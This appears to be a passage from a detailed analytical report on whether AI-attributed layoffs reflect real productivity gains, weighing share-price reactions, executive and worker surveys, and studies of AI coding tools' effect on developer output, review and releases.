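Mark Ma, a professor of business administration at the University of Pittsburgh, looked at layoffs that companies linked to AI. *90% of executives say AI hasn’t boosted productivity* (Ma, 2026) describes an analysis of hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by listed American companies over five years. The average share-price reaction to the layoffs was close to zero. A few companies' shares jumped, including Block's, but the reaction to more than half of the layoffs was negative or close to zero.

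The second of those results adds little to the first. If reactions are spread evenly around zero, half are negative, and counting those "close to zero" brings the total to more than half. The average is more informative, but it resembles what Farber and Hallock found for layoffs outside manufacturing long before generative AI existed. It gives no sign that naming AI helps or hurts a company's shares.

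Ma suggests that investors respond weakly because AI layoffs do hidden harm, chiefly by frightening the remaining staff. He and his colleagues analysed millions of reviews that employees posted on Glassdoor and found that comments about AI were much more negative than the reviews as a whole. Job security was the most negative topic. The tone worsened sharply when a company announced layoffs due to AI. Productivity, calculated from company accounts, tended to be lower where employees were more negative about AI.

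The researchers also measured how managers talked about AI in about 10,000 earnings-call transcripts. Managers were consistently optimistic, and their optimism had no significant relationship to productivity. According to the Miami Herald's *As students protest artificial intelligence, Pitt professor cautions*, the team has used the same kinds of data to build an AI Sentiment Tracker covering more than 3,200 firms.

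Noisy productivity figures cannot fully explain the result about managers, because the same figures correlated with what employees wrote. A simpler explanation is that if almost every manager sounds pleased with AI, their tone cannot distinguish the companies where it works from those where it doesn't. Signalling theory predicts this pooling when managers can make a claim freely whether or not it is true.

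Ma's evidence does not fully support his conclusion that fear of AI lowers productivity. Falling sales could cause both, by reducing revenue per employee and giving staff good reason to worry about their jobs. The drop in sentiment after AI layoffs is more persuasive because it was measured by comparing employees' comments before and after an event. But any layoff upsets the people who remain, so isolating the effect of mentioning AI would require a comparison with layoffs blamed on something else.

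Ma writes that some companies began laying people off before they spent heavily on AI, to free up money for it. AI is therefore very unlikely to have been doing those workers' jobs already.

### CNBC's count of 23 companies

The most widely repeated figure comes from CNBC, which in May 2026 looked at 23 S&P 500 companies that had announced layoffs connected with AI. TechNews' *「AI 降本」淪票房毒藥？* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the count, says that shares in 56% of the companies fell, by an average of 25%. Its headline says that investors had long since stopped believing the story that AI cuts costs.

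According to the newsletter Briefs, CNBC compared each company's share price on 15 May with its price on the day it announced layoffs, and 13 of the 23 were lower. If each share had been equally likely to rise or fall, there would still have been about a one-in-three chance of 13 or more falling.

The 25% fall is an average for only the 13 stocks that fell. If the other ten had not moved, the average fall for all 23 would have been 14%. If those ten had gained an average of 32.5%, the average change for all 23 would have been zero.

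CNBC's comparison is also a poor test of the AI explanation because it differs from an event study in two ways. It covers different lengths of time, with months for a company that announced layoffs the previous autumn but only weeks for one that announced them in April. It also doesn't adjust the reported falls for movements in the market or the industry. The 2026 sell-off in software shares, for example, would have lowered a software company's share price whether or not it had laid anyone off.

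Large falls in share prices are common over several months anyway. If a share's abnormal return typically varies by 5 points over three days, and each day's return is independent of the last, it varies by about 32 points over six months. In a group of such shares with no upward or downward trend, the ones that fell would be down about 25% on average. Share prices move less on ordinary days than around announcements, so this estimate overstates what chance would produce, but chance could still account for much of CNBC's figure.

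### Why a weak reaction does not rule out the motive

None of this evidence supports the claim that investors generally reward AI layoffs. Managers could still be blaming AI to please investors, as critics say, because their motive depends on what they expected when they wrote the announcement. The managers in Goldman's data could not have known Goldman's results at that point. Ma found that managers expect AI investment and job cuts to raise the company's value. They may be wrong, but a few well-publicised jumps in share prices could sustain that belief even if the average change is zero.

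Even when shares fell, the AI explanation may have made the fall smaller. Suppose a company worth $10 billion would lose 6% of its value if it blamed a layoff on weak orders, but loses only 2% because it talks about AI. The explanation has saved its shareholders $400 million, at least until the next results, but an event study would record only the 2% fall because the 6% fall never happened. Farber and Hallock's comparison of stated reasons comes closest to estimating the difference, but it compares different companies, which had different problems.

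Layoff announcements often coincide with other news. A company may announce layoffs, quarterly results and a new sales forecast within an hour, and the share price reacts to all three. If disappointing sales take 5% off the shares and the layoffs add 3%, the abnormal return is about −2%, and a reader may wrongly conclude that investors disliked the layoffs.

Researchers can drop layoff announcements that come close to other news, but this can remove most of the sample. About two-thirds of the layoffs Farber and Hallock studied came within ten days of a dividend or earnings announcement or within 100 days after another layoff by the same company. In the 1990s the average share-price reaction was −0.23% for the isolated layoffs and +0.03% for the rest, so nearby news can make investors' reaction to a layoff look more favorable than it was.

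A rise in the share price would be just as hard to interpret. Investors may bid up the shares after a layoff because they believe the company's AI works, or simply because they expect a lower wage bill. A company that cuts $100 million a year from its costs without losing sales is worth more whichever of the four explanations is true.

A better test would compare companies with similar results and similar layoffs, where only some of the companies mentioned AI. It would track their shares against the market and their industry for a year or two after the announcement. If investors had believed false claims, shares in the companies that made them should lag as the promised savings fail to appear. This test is still imperfect, because companies with good AI tools have more reason to mention them. An experiment could avoid that problem by showing professional investors the same invented company,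 with the same accounts and layoff, and changing only the reason given for the layoff.

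## What managers and workers say in surveys

Share prices show how investors reacted to a firm's explanation, but not whether its managers believed it. Researchers can ask managers directly in surveys, and anonymous respondents have less reason to make their firm look good than a chief executive on an earnings call. But the most reliable surveys cover how AI has changed firms' staffing, not whether firms have been honest about it. Most were also conducted between November 2025 and February 2026, before the 2026 improvements in AI agents.

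### The Census Bureau's 2%

The largest survey is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, with a sample of about 1.2 million businesses. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed answers to extra questions about AI that the bureau began asking in November 2025. About 117,000 businesses answered, a response rate of around 10%. Of these firms, 18% used AI in at least one business function, such as marketing or IT, and AI had reduced employment in "only 2% of firms".

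The 2% in the abstract could refer to all firms or only to those using AI. Of every 1,000 firms, about 180 use AI. If the figure covers all firms, 20 of them cut jobs, or one in nine AI users, but if it covers only AI users, fewer than four did. It more likely covers only AI users, because one version of the abstract also says that 66% of "firms" use AI to help staff with tasks, which can only mean 66% of users.

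On either reading, few firms had cut jobs because of AI, but the figure doesn't show how many workers those firms employed, since a bank with 200,000 staff counts as much as a café with five. Weighting firms by employment raises the share using AI from 18% to 32%, and it could also raise the share cutting jobs.

Firms that used AI in more functions, and spent more on running it, were more likely to report job cuts. Once Bonney and colleagues accounted for both, employees' own use of AI for their tasks had no significant link with cuts. This suggests that replacing people takes a reorganisation, and that giving employees AI tools is not enough. It could also mean that firms already determined to save money put AI into more of their business.

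### What executives report and what they expect

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks run three of the four survey panels. The American and British panels recruit by telephone, confirm each person's position and don't pay participants, which keeps out people who pose as executives for a fee.

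The executives reported how AI had "affected the number of employees in your business over the past three years" by choosing one of five answers, from a rise of more than 5% to a fall of more than 5%. More than 90% said it had had no effect. The average effect was a fall of 0.09% in the United States and 0.14% in Britain.

Their expectations for the next three years were quite different. About 26% thought AI would reduce their staff, 18% by less than 5% and 8% by more. The average expected fall in staff was 0.7% across the four countries, 1.2% in the United States and 1.4% in Britain. British firms that predicted a reduction expected about two-thirds of it to come from hiring fewer people, so layoffs would be fewer than the total fall suggests.

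This is the best survey evidence that firms cut jobs in anticipation of AI's effects. Executives had seen little effect from AI so far but expected much more, so those who cut jobs because of it in early 2026 were probably acting mostly on forecasts. A Harvard Business Review survey from January 2026 also suggests this, as only 2% of executives attributed large cuts to AI already in use. That figure excludes smaller cuts, and such a survey cannot show whether executives believed their forecasts or just found them convenient.

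The forecasts deserve moderate weight. In about 40,000 earlier employment forecasts from these panels, firms that predicted growth ten percentage points higher than others went on to grow only about 4.7 points faster. Expectations about AI also changed quickly. In early 2025 British executives expected it to reduce their staff by 0.8% over three years, and less than a year later they expected a 1.4% reduction.

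British firms whose employment had grown less in 2025 expected AI to cut more jobs, even after Yotzov and colleagues accounted for size, industry and several other differences. Managers of struggling firms may be blaming AI for cuts they would have to make anyway. Or they may have the most reason to reorganise around AI, as research on past recessions suggests. The survey results are consistent with both explanations.

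### Finance chiefs on software jobs

In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 750 senior finance executives at American firms more detailed questions between November 2025 and January 2026. The executives chose from ranges to estimate how using AI had affected their firm's total employment, revenue, output per worker and other results over the past 12 months, and how they expected it to affect these results over the next 12.

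The surveyed firms reported that AI had almost no effect on their employment in 2025. For 2026, firms with at least 500 employees expected AI to reduce their staff by 0.7%, while smaller firms expected it to increase theirs by about 0.08% on average. Weighted to represent the economy, the answers imply about 502,000 fewer jobs, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 78,000 to 925,000.

The executives also described in their own words which roles AI had replaced or enhanced, or which they expected it to. Half wrote that it would replace none, and 44% described some replacement. For computer and IT occupations, which include software developers, they mentioned replacement about 60 times for every 100 mentions of enhancement. For office and administrative support, they mentioned it about 200 times for every 100. If anything, the method overstates replacement, because a firm that mentioned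 both for the same occupation was counted only as replacing it.

That is weak support for the claim that AI had made developers unnecessary by early 2026. It also doesn't show that developers' jobs were safe, because the researchers counted mentions rather than people. A firm whose developers are "enhanced" may still want fewer of them.

### Planning cuts without a measured gain

In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 89% of executives also reported that AI had not changed productivity at their firm. Critics can fairly ask why anyone would plan to cut staff based on that result. Part of the explanation is that the survey question defined productivity as the volume of sales per employee.

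Suppose a firm has 100 employees and sells $20 million a year. AI saves everyone 5% of their time, but sales don't change and nobody leaves. Sales per employee remain at $200,000, so a manager answering a survey honestly would say that productivity has not risen. The figure rises to about $210,500 only when the firm leaves five posts empty. The manager can see the spare time before any gain appears in the accounts, and the job cut itself produces the gain.

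In a survey by Baslandze and colleagues, finance chiefs thought AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025, but the effects they reported on revenue and employment implied a gain of only 0.6%. For 2026, the implied gain was 1.8%, the same as the gain they thought AI had already produced in 2025. The researchers suggest that the gap arises because revenue arrives late and better quality does not immediately increase sales. Optimism would explain the gap just as well, and the 2026 figure is a forecast by the same people.

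Executives may also expect the tools to improve, which was a reasonable expectation in January 2026. But they didn't have much personal experience to base it on, since respondents in the four-country survey used AI for about an hour and a half a week.

The need to pay for AI explains few of these plans. The median large firm in the finance chiefs' survey intended to spend $300,000 on AI in 2026, roughly the cost of two developers. Job cuts to fund AI therefore make sense mainly at the few companies that build data centres or develop AI themselves. Finance chiefs also rated lower labour costs as a weaker reason for investing in AI than more efficient production, at 2.0 compared with 2.9 on a scale from 0 to 4. Larger firms gave labour costs more weight than smaller ones did.

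TechInformed (2026) describes a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis in which the reasons early adopters gave for using AI did not consistently match later results in their industries. Staff cuts don't prove that AI is profitable, either. *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026) reports a Gartner survey in which 80% of companies had reduced their workforce, but the reductions were not correlated with higher returns.

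### Why heavy users in Europe hire more

The European Central Bank's survey of about 5,000 firms seems to contradict the gloomier forecasts. Lebastard and Sondermann (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used its data from the second and fourth quarters of 2025 to compare firms of similar size, age, profitability and outlook in the same industry and country. Firms that used AI at all were as likely to be adding staff as firms that didn't, and firms that used it heavily were about 4% more likely to be doing so.

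Only 7% of euro-area firms were heavy users of AI, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. The positive result comes from small firms. AI had no clear effect on employment at large firms, which make most of the AI-attributed layoffs in the news. The comparison also cannot establish that AI caused the hiring, because a firm with a promising new product may adopt AI and recruit for the same reason.

Firms' reasons for using AI mattered more for jobs than whether they used it. *Adopting and investing in AI* (Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, 2026) describes the questions the survey added about those reasons. Firms that used AI for research and innovation were growing. The 15% of AI users that named lower labour costs as a reason hired less and laid off more. The favourable average therefore hides a minority of employers that behave much as critics say, although the survey doesn't show whether AI had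 taken over work at those firms or they were simply cutting costs.

Firms' expectations also depend on the time horizon, and a firm can sincerely expect to add staff soon and cut jobs later. Firms planning to invest in AI expected to add staff over the next year, but more than a quarter of German firms expected AI to lead to job cuts within five years, according to an Ifo Institute survey that RTÉ reported.

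### The poll in which 59% admitted to emphasising AI

In December 2025 Resume.org, a site for building résumés, asked 1,000 US hiring managers about using AI to explain layoffs or hiring slowdowns. Of these, 59% said their company emphasised AI because it "plays better with stakeholders than saying the real reason is financial constraints", in the wording quoted by HR Dive. None of the surveys above included a question about whether managers use AI as an excuse.

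This survey response is the most direct admission of motive available, and people seldom admit to something discreditable unless there is some truth in it. The share of managers who admitted it is much less reliable. Only 17% said the description fitted their company exactly, while 42% said "somewhat", which could include a manager who mentioned both AI and a tight budget in the same announcement. The question also combined layoffs with hiring freezes, and it gave respondents a damaging explanation to accept instead of letting them describe their own.

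In the same poll, about 45% said AI had had little or no effect on staffing at their company. If everyone answered both questions, between 4% and 45% of all companies polled were among the 59% that stressed AI and also saw little or no effect from it. The poll is therefore consistent with widespread AI washing, but also with nearly all the companies that stressed AI having seen some effect.

The poll recruited people through an online platform and used a screening question to confirm that they knew about hiring decisions, but people who know about hiring don't necessarily help word layoff announcements. Yotzov and colleagues also warn that as many as 80% of respondents can be impostors in paid online surveys of people such as senior executives. If 80% of this poll's respondents were impostors who picked at random among three answers, two of which counted as yes, about 67% of the impostors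 would have said yes. An overall figure of 59% would then mean that only 28% of the real managers said yes.

Resume.org also gains publicity from striking results, and its figures vary considerably between polls. In September 2025, according to *6 in 10 Companies Plan To Lay Off Employees in 2026* (2025), business leaders named economic uncertainty as the main driver of layoffs, at 55%, with AI third at 35%. Three months later, AI came first, at 44%. The other leading reasons in the later poll were restructuring and budget constraints, so the shift may have come from different answer options as much as from changes in actual conditions.

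The poll makes the motive plausible but gives no usable estimate of how common it is. A central bank with a verified panel could get one from a list experiment, which wouldn't require any executive to admit to the practice. Half the executives would see four harmless statements about staffing and report how many applied to their firm, without saying which. The other half would see the same four statements plus a fifth, saying that the firm had stressed AI to avoid talking about its finances. If the first group averaged 1.9 and the second 2.1, the difference of 0.2 would imply that about 20% of firms had done so.

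### What laid-off workers say

Workers know what their employer told them about a layoff, but they weren't there when managers decided on it. In the first quarter of 2026, the polling firm Gallup asked Americans who were unemployed because of a layoff to give the main reason for it in their own words. *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing* (James and Pendell, 2026) reports that only 1% named AI or automation. The most common answers were restructuring (15%), cost cutting (11%) and the economy (11%), according to the staffing firm 4 Corner Resources (2026).

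Gallup cautions that the 1% may understate AI's role, because a manager can restructure a department around AI and tell the staff only about the restructuring. The figure also leaves out everyone who had already found another job. But if employers routinely gave AI as an excuse to the people they dismissed, more of those people should have reported it. The result is consistent with New York's filings, in which companies that discussed AI with investors did not cite it to the state.

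Resume Genius' *2026 AI Layoffs Report* (2026), by contrast, found that 53% of 1,000 Americans laid off in the previous two years believed AI or automation had played a role. Of all respondents, 22% said their employer had told them directly that AI or automation had replaced them, and 31% only suspected it. Among technology workers, 75% believed AI had contributed and 39% said their employer had told them so.

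People are much more likely to suspect that AI played some part than to name it unprompted as the main cause. The poll also took place on 29 July 2026, after five months in which AI was the top reason employers gave in Challenger's count, so both the tools and the news coverage had changed since Gallup's survey.

Those differences do not fully explain the 22%. At least 1.5 million Americans lose their jobs each month. Even if only a quarter of them met the poll's definition of a layoff, 22% would mean that employers told more than 80,000 people a month that AI was the reason, or about 900,000 in eleven months. Challenger counted about 142,000 such layoffs from January to November 2026. Public announcements miss many layoffs at small firms, and the poll covers a longer period, but a gap that large suggests that an online poll by another résumé site attracted unusually many people who had an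 AI-related layoff to report.

Gallup also found that technology workers who used AI less than monthly were three times as likely to have been laid off as those who used it more often. Employers may be keeping staff who work well with AI, or frequent users may have held different jobs. In either case, AI can influence who is laid off without being the reason for the layoffs.

Employees were more optimistic than executives about AI's effect on jobs. In December 2025, about 3,000 Americans answered the same questions as the executives. Yotzov and colleagues found that employees on average expected AI to raise employment at their firm by 0.5% over three years, while US executives expected it to fall by 1.2%. Fear of losing jobs to AI could weaken workers' position in pay negotiations, but the average employee apparently did not expect such losses. Developers may have thought differently.

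### Why the percentages differ so much

In surveys taken within weeks of each other at the end of 2025, the share of firms using AI ranged from 18% to 78%. The Federal Reserve (2026) attributes the gap partly to weighting. The 18% figure gives each firm equal weight, while the 78% figure, from the Atlanta Fed's panel, weights firms by employment. If nine firms have 10 employees each, one has 910, and only the largest uses AI, then 10% of firms use AI but 91% of workers are at a firm that does.

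Weighting explains only part of the gap, because it raises the Census figure to 32%. The Census Bureau asks about AI use over two weeks. The Atlanta Fed shows executives on its panel a list of technologies, including machine learning and robotics, and asks which ones their business currently uses. Seeing a list reminds people of technologies they would not have thought to call AI.

The figures on job losses differ even more in what they count.

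| Survey | Who answered | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonney and colleagues | US businesses, from November 2025 | Firms, probably AI users only, where AI had reduced employment | 2% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Executives in four countries, November 2025 to January 2026 | Firms expecting AI to reduce employment within three years | 26% |
| Baslandze and colleagues | US finance executives, November 2025 to January 2026 | Firms describing roles that AI had replaced or would replace | 44% |
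| James and Pendell | Unemployed Americans, early 2026 | Laid-off people naming AI as the main cause | 1% |
| Resume Genius | Americans laid off in the past two years, July 2026 | Laid-off people who think AI played any part | 53% |

One company could contribute to both the low and the high figures. For example, a software firm with 500 employees might have dismissed nobody because of AI by January 2026 but plan to cut 30 support and testing jobs over the next two years. It would report no job cuts due to AI to the Census Bureau and no past effect to the Atlanta Fed, but it would count among the firms that expect a reduction and those that describe roles AI would replace. If it later told a dismissed tester that it was restructuring, the tester would probably write that reason for Gallup and might tick "suspected AI" in an online poll.

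The consulting firm McKinsey's 2026 figure, 14% reporting a smaller workforce, is harder to interpret. AI is far more common among the organisations it surveys, and 88% of those in its 2025 survey used it. Even if AI users behave identically in both surveys, a sample with 88% users should contain nearly five times as many AI-related cuts as one with 18%. If the Census Bureau's 2% refers to all firms, adjusting for this would raise it to about 10%, close to McKinsey's figure. If it refers only to AI users, McKinsey's respondents were seven times as likely to report a reduction, and the size of their companies, the later date or the wording of the question would have to explain the gap.

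## Whether AI makes developers productive enough to need fewer of them

Most executives surveyed around the start of 2026 saw no effect of AI on productivity, but few of them write code. Researchers can measure developers' work more directly, by timing tasks or counting finished changes. A company that says AI has made its developers 30% more productive may mean that they finish individual tasks faster, that it ships more software, or that it needs fewer people. A developer can write a feature in half the time, but it may still ship on the same day because it has to wait for a security check. A company that ships more software may also keep all its developers and sell the additional software.

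### Trials of the early tools

The best evidence on the first AI coding tools comes from three field experiments with about 4,900 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company in 2022 and 2023. The companies gave a randomly chosen group of developers access to GitHub Copilot, which then mostly suggested the next few lines of code. Cui, Demirer and colleagues, in *The effects of generative AI on high-skilled work*, found that developers who used it completed 26% more tasks, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. They measured tasks by counting pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues usually review before merging.

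AI slowed experienced developers down in a trial that METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%; METR, 2026), but the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster. A manager who relied on such impressions in 2025 could have greatly overestimated the gain without intending to mislead anyone.

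The two results are compatible. Copilot's early users included many junior staff doing ordinary company work, while METR's developers had years of experience with large, mature projects and may have lost time correcting AI suggestions that missed things they knew about the code.

### Why the slowdown result is out of date

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time the original developers' tasks took 18% less time with AI, and the new developers' tasks took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

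METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they kept certain tasks out of the trial to avoid doing them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part.

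*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of the same data, estimated a speed-up of 6% across all tasks but 12% on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers were more likely to keep tasks of that kind out of the trial, it missed some of the largest savings.

Surveys produce much higher estimates. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, 87 of them software engineers, how much AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but median estimates of the value of their work were 1.4 to 2 times as high as without AI, depending on the question. People may use AI to build things that would have taken a long time by hand but are not worth much, such as an interactive dashboard for a minor project.

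Even the lower figures may be too high. The median respondent recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, but METR's trial that spring was finding a slowdown among a different group of people. METR's own staff, who knew about this discrepancy, reported smaller gains than any other group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to answer.

In another experiment, METR (2026) used an AI model to estimate how long tasks would have taken without AI, based on records of seven staff members' work in January 2026. It estimated that the work would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long. These figures cover only tasks for which the staff chose to use a coding agent, so they cannot be applied to a whole job.

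The tools have since improved. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, gave people eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. They were randomly assigned either Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-times speed-up from changing the model alone. The pilot did not include anyone working without AI, and the task had a clear score that an agent could keep trying to improve, which much company software lacks. Still, the result makes the 19% slowdown, measured with the tools of early 2025, a poor guide to a layoff in late 2026.

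### A company that doubled its code changes

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity, measured by merged pull requests per engineer, within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

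Developers can meet a target for pull requests by splitting one change into two, but the researchers found little sign of that. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests as a whole. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

AI may not have caused all of the doubling in output. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and used coworkers whose AI use had not changed to account for anything that affected the whole company that month. Their main estimate is that using AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. The rest of the increase reached everyone at once in early 2026, and might be explained by better models, automated code review or something unrelated to AI. The researchers therefore estimate that AI multiplied output by between about 1.5 and 2.09.

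The size of the effect is less certain than that range suggests. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, estimate average gains after adoption of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The methods probably understate a gain that grows with use, because they attribute the steep rise in early 2026 to the time period rather than to adoption.

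The gains also varied widely. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output, average users gained 5% to 26%, and light users gained nothing. Heavy use may partly result from high productivity, since someone who ships a lot of code has more occasions to use AI. Output rose by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. A bank that maintains twenty-year-old software therefore has little reason to expect this company's results.

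The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, and AI-written changes did not need unusually many bug fixes afterward. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weaker evidence about security flaws or tangled code, which may take years to cause problems.

He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for the industry, because the company paid for unlimited use of AI tools and had many new projects. Its spending on the main tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. The higher amount is about 5% of a developer's $200,000 salary, so the tool could easily pay for itself if the extra changes were worth having.

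Output per developer doubled at the company, but the number of people submitting code also grew. Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold while pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, which implies that about 50% more people were submitting code each month. Some of them may have been managers who had returned to programming, so the increase does not measure growth in headcount. Still, the company evidently used the gain to build more software, which a shrinking business may not do.

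### Where the gain disappears between code and release

Someone still has to check those changes. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each handled about twice as many pull requests. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while an AI system reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. Human reviewers also commented on fewer of them, 21% compared with 39%. AI-written changes took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merge.

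Human review of code has declined elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at open-source projects run by 224 organisations that develop AI. It reports that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and typically about eight percentage points fewer of those with a trace. That gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, so a few prolific users of AI probably account for it. The review rate fell below 30% for people who ran fleets of agents.

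Review capacity can limit how much AI raises a team's output. Suppose a team writes ten changes a week and its reviewers can check twelve. If AI lets the team write 25, it can still ship only twelve, unless it checks less carefully or lets AI do the checking. Without those changes, the amount of code written rises by 150% but the amount shipped rises by only 20%.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured this loss among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who was similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Comparing developers from the same period would have been misleading, because many who appeared not to use AI were using it privately. The table shows the change about five to seven months after adoption. A commit is a small batch of saved changes,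 and a release is a version of the software packaged for people to use.

| What the researchers counted | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer | Agents working alone | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
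| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured | 1.3 times |

The often-quoted figures of 180% more coding activity and 30% more releases come from the last column, which adds up effects on different groups of developers. Nobody measured a 180% gain in a single group that adopted all three tools in turn. Claude Code's users released 29% more, but the estimated effects of GitHub's and OpenAI's agents on releases were close to zero.

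Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two. An elasticity of zero would mean the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At 0.25, extra code is a poor substitute for the people who review it, test it and decide what to release, so even unlimited code would raise final output by only a limited amount.

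Releases are an imperfect measure of finished software. A team that ships every second Friday will show no increase even if each release contains twice as many features, so the 30% could understate the gain. But more products do not always mean more value. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings they received in their first three months did not rise. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings grew from 79% to 86%. These figures also leave out business and internal software, which is what developers at large employers mostly work on.

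The loss may shrink as AI takes over later stages. Agents working alone increased pull requests more than commits because they prepare the whole pull request themselves, and automated review is already common at the company in He's study. The GitHub data on individual developers also stop in December 2025, a few weeks after Anthropic released Opus 4.5, and the effect on commits among the earliest users of Claude Code rose sharply after that release.

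### What AI laboratories report about their own engineers

AI laboratories get the newest models first and use them heavily, so their experience gives an early view of what other employers may see. But they also sell these tools, or hope to, and choose which figures to publish.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated how often the company's agents finish research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. It was 79% for monitoring model training but only 25% for writing the code that runs models for customers. OpenAI's decision to publish the 25% suggests that it was not only trying to advertise its agents.

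An agent that finishes 46% of tasks unaided does not save developers 46% of their time. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, and giving it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the developer still has to do the task by hand. At a 23% success rate, the average task then takes 0.5 + 0.77 × 3 = 2.8 hours, which saves only 6%. At 46%, it takes 2.1 hours and saves 29%. Delegating in the same way could therefore have gone from barely worthwhile to very useful between March and October. Failed attempts often leave something usable, which would increase the saving, but unnoticed mistakes would reduce it.

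*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI still describes people as central to AI development. It also puts some researchers' use of coding agents at up to $23,000 a day. That is more than a developer earning $200,000 a year makes in a month, so an ordinary employer could not save money by copying the heaviest users.

The share of code written by AI can be a misleading guide to how many developers a company needs. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports that AI's share of Google's new code rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by the autumn of 2025 and then to 75%, with human developers reviewing the code. Yet Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, said in October 2026 that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to them, and that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own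 AI progress. Both can be true because typing code is only part of a developer's work. Google cannot dismiss three-quarters of its developers if people still have to decide what almost every change should do, even when AI writes three-quarters of the lines.

Anthropic reported an even more striking number, that its Mythos model had increased the amount of code its staff merged eightfold. METR (2026) cautioned that code output is difficult to translate into research productivity. Another METR note attempts the conversion. In its simplest version, if coding takes up a share β of a researcher's time and code output rises M-fold, the researcher's overall output rises by

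U = M^β

U is about 1.9 if M = 8 and coding is 30% of the job, an illustrative share, and about 2.8 if coding is 50%. METR (2026) found that for an eightfold rise, the result depends little on how easily researchers can substitute code for other work. But the formula treats every line of code as equally useful, and agents tend to write longer code than people do, so even 1.9 could be too high.

METR also spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic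 removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, citing confidentiality, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning. Faster progress in AI models also does not necessarily mean that firms need fewer engineers.

Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, were more sceptical of what the newest models can do alone. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of employees. But developers can benefit from AI without handing over a whole job. Epoch AI studied the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and found that on a small but growing share of days, one contributor produced work that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. Those time estimates are rough because AI models made them.

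### From productivity to headcount

A 25% productivity gain does not mean that a company needs 25% fewer developers. If 100 developers each produce 25% more, 80 can do the work of the original 100, because 80 × 1.25 = 100. The number needed also depends on how much of the job speeds up and how much software the company wants:

N = 100 × D × (1 − s + s/(1 + g))

Here N is the number of developers needed for every 100 before, D is the demand for their work compared with before, s is the share of the job that AI speeds up, and g is the gain on that share.

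| Situation | Calculation | Developers needed | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% gain across the whole job, same output | 100 ÷ 1.25 | 80 | 20% |
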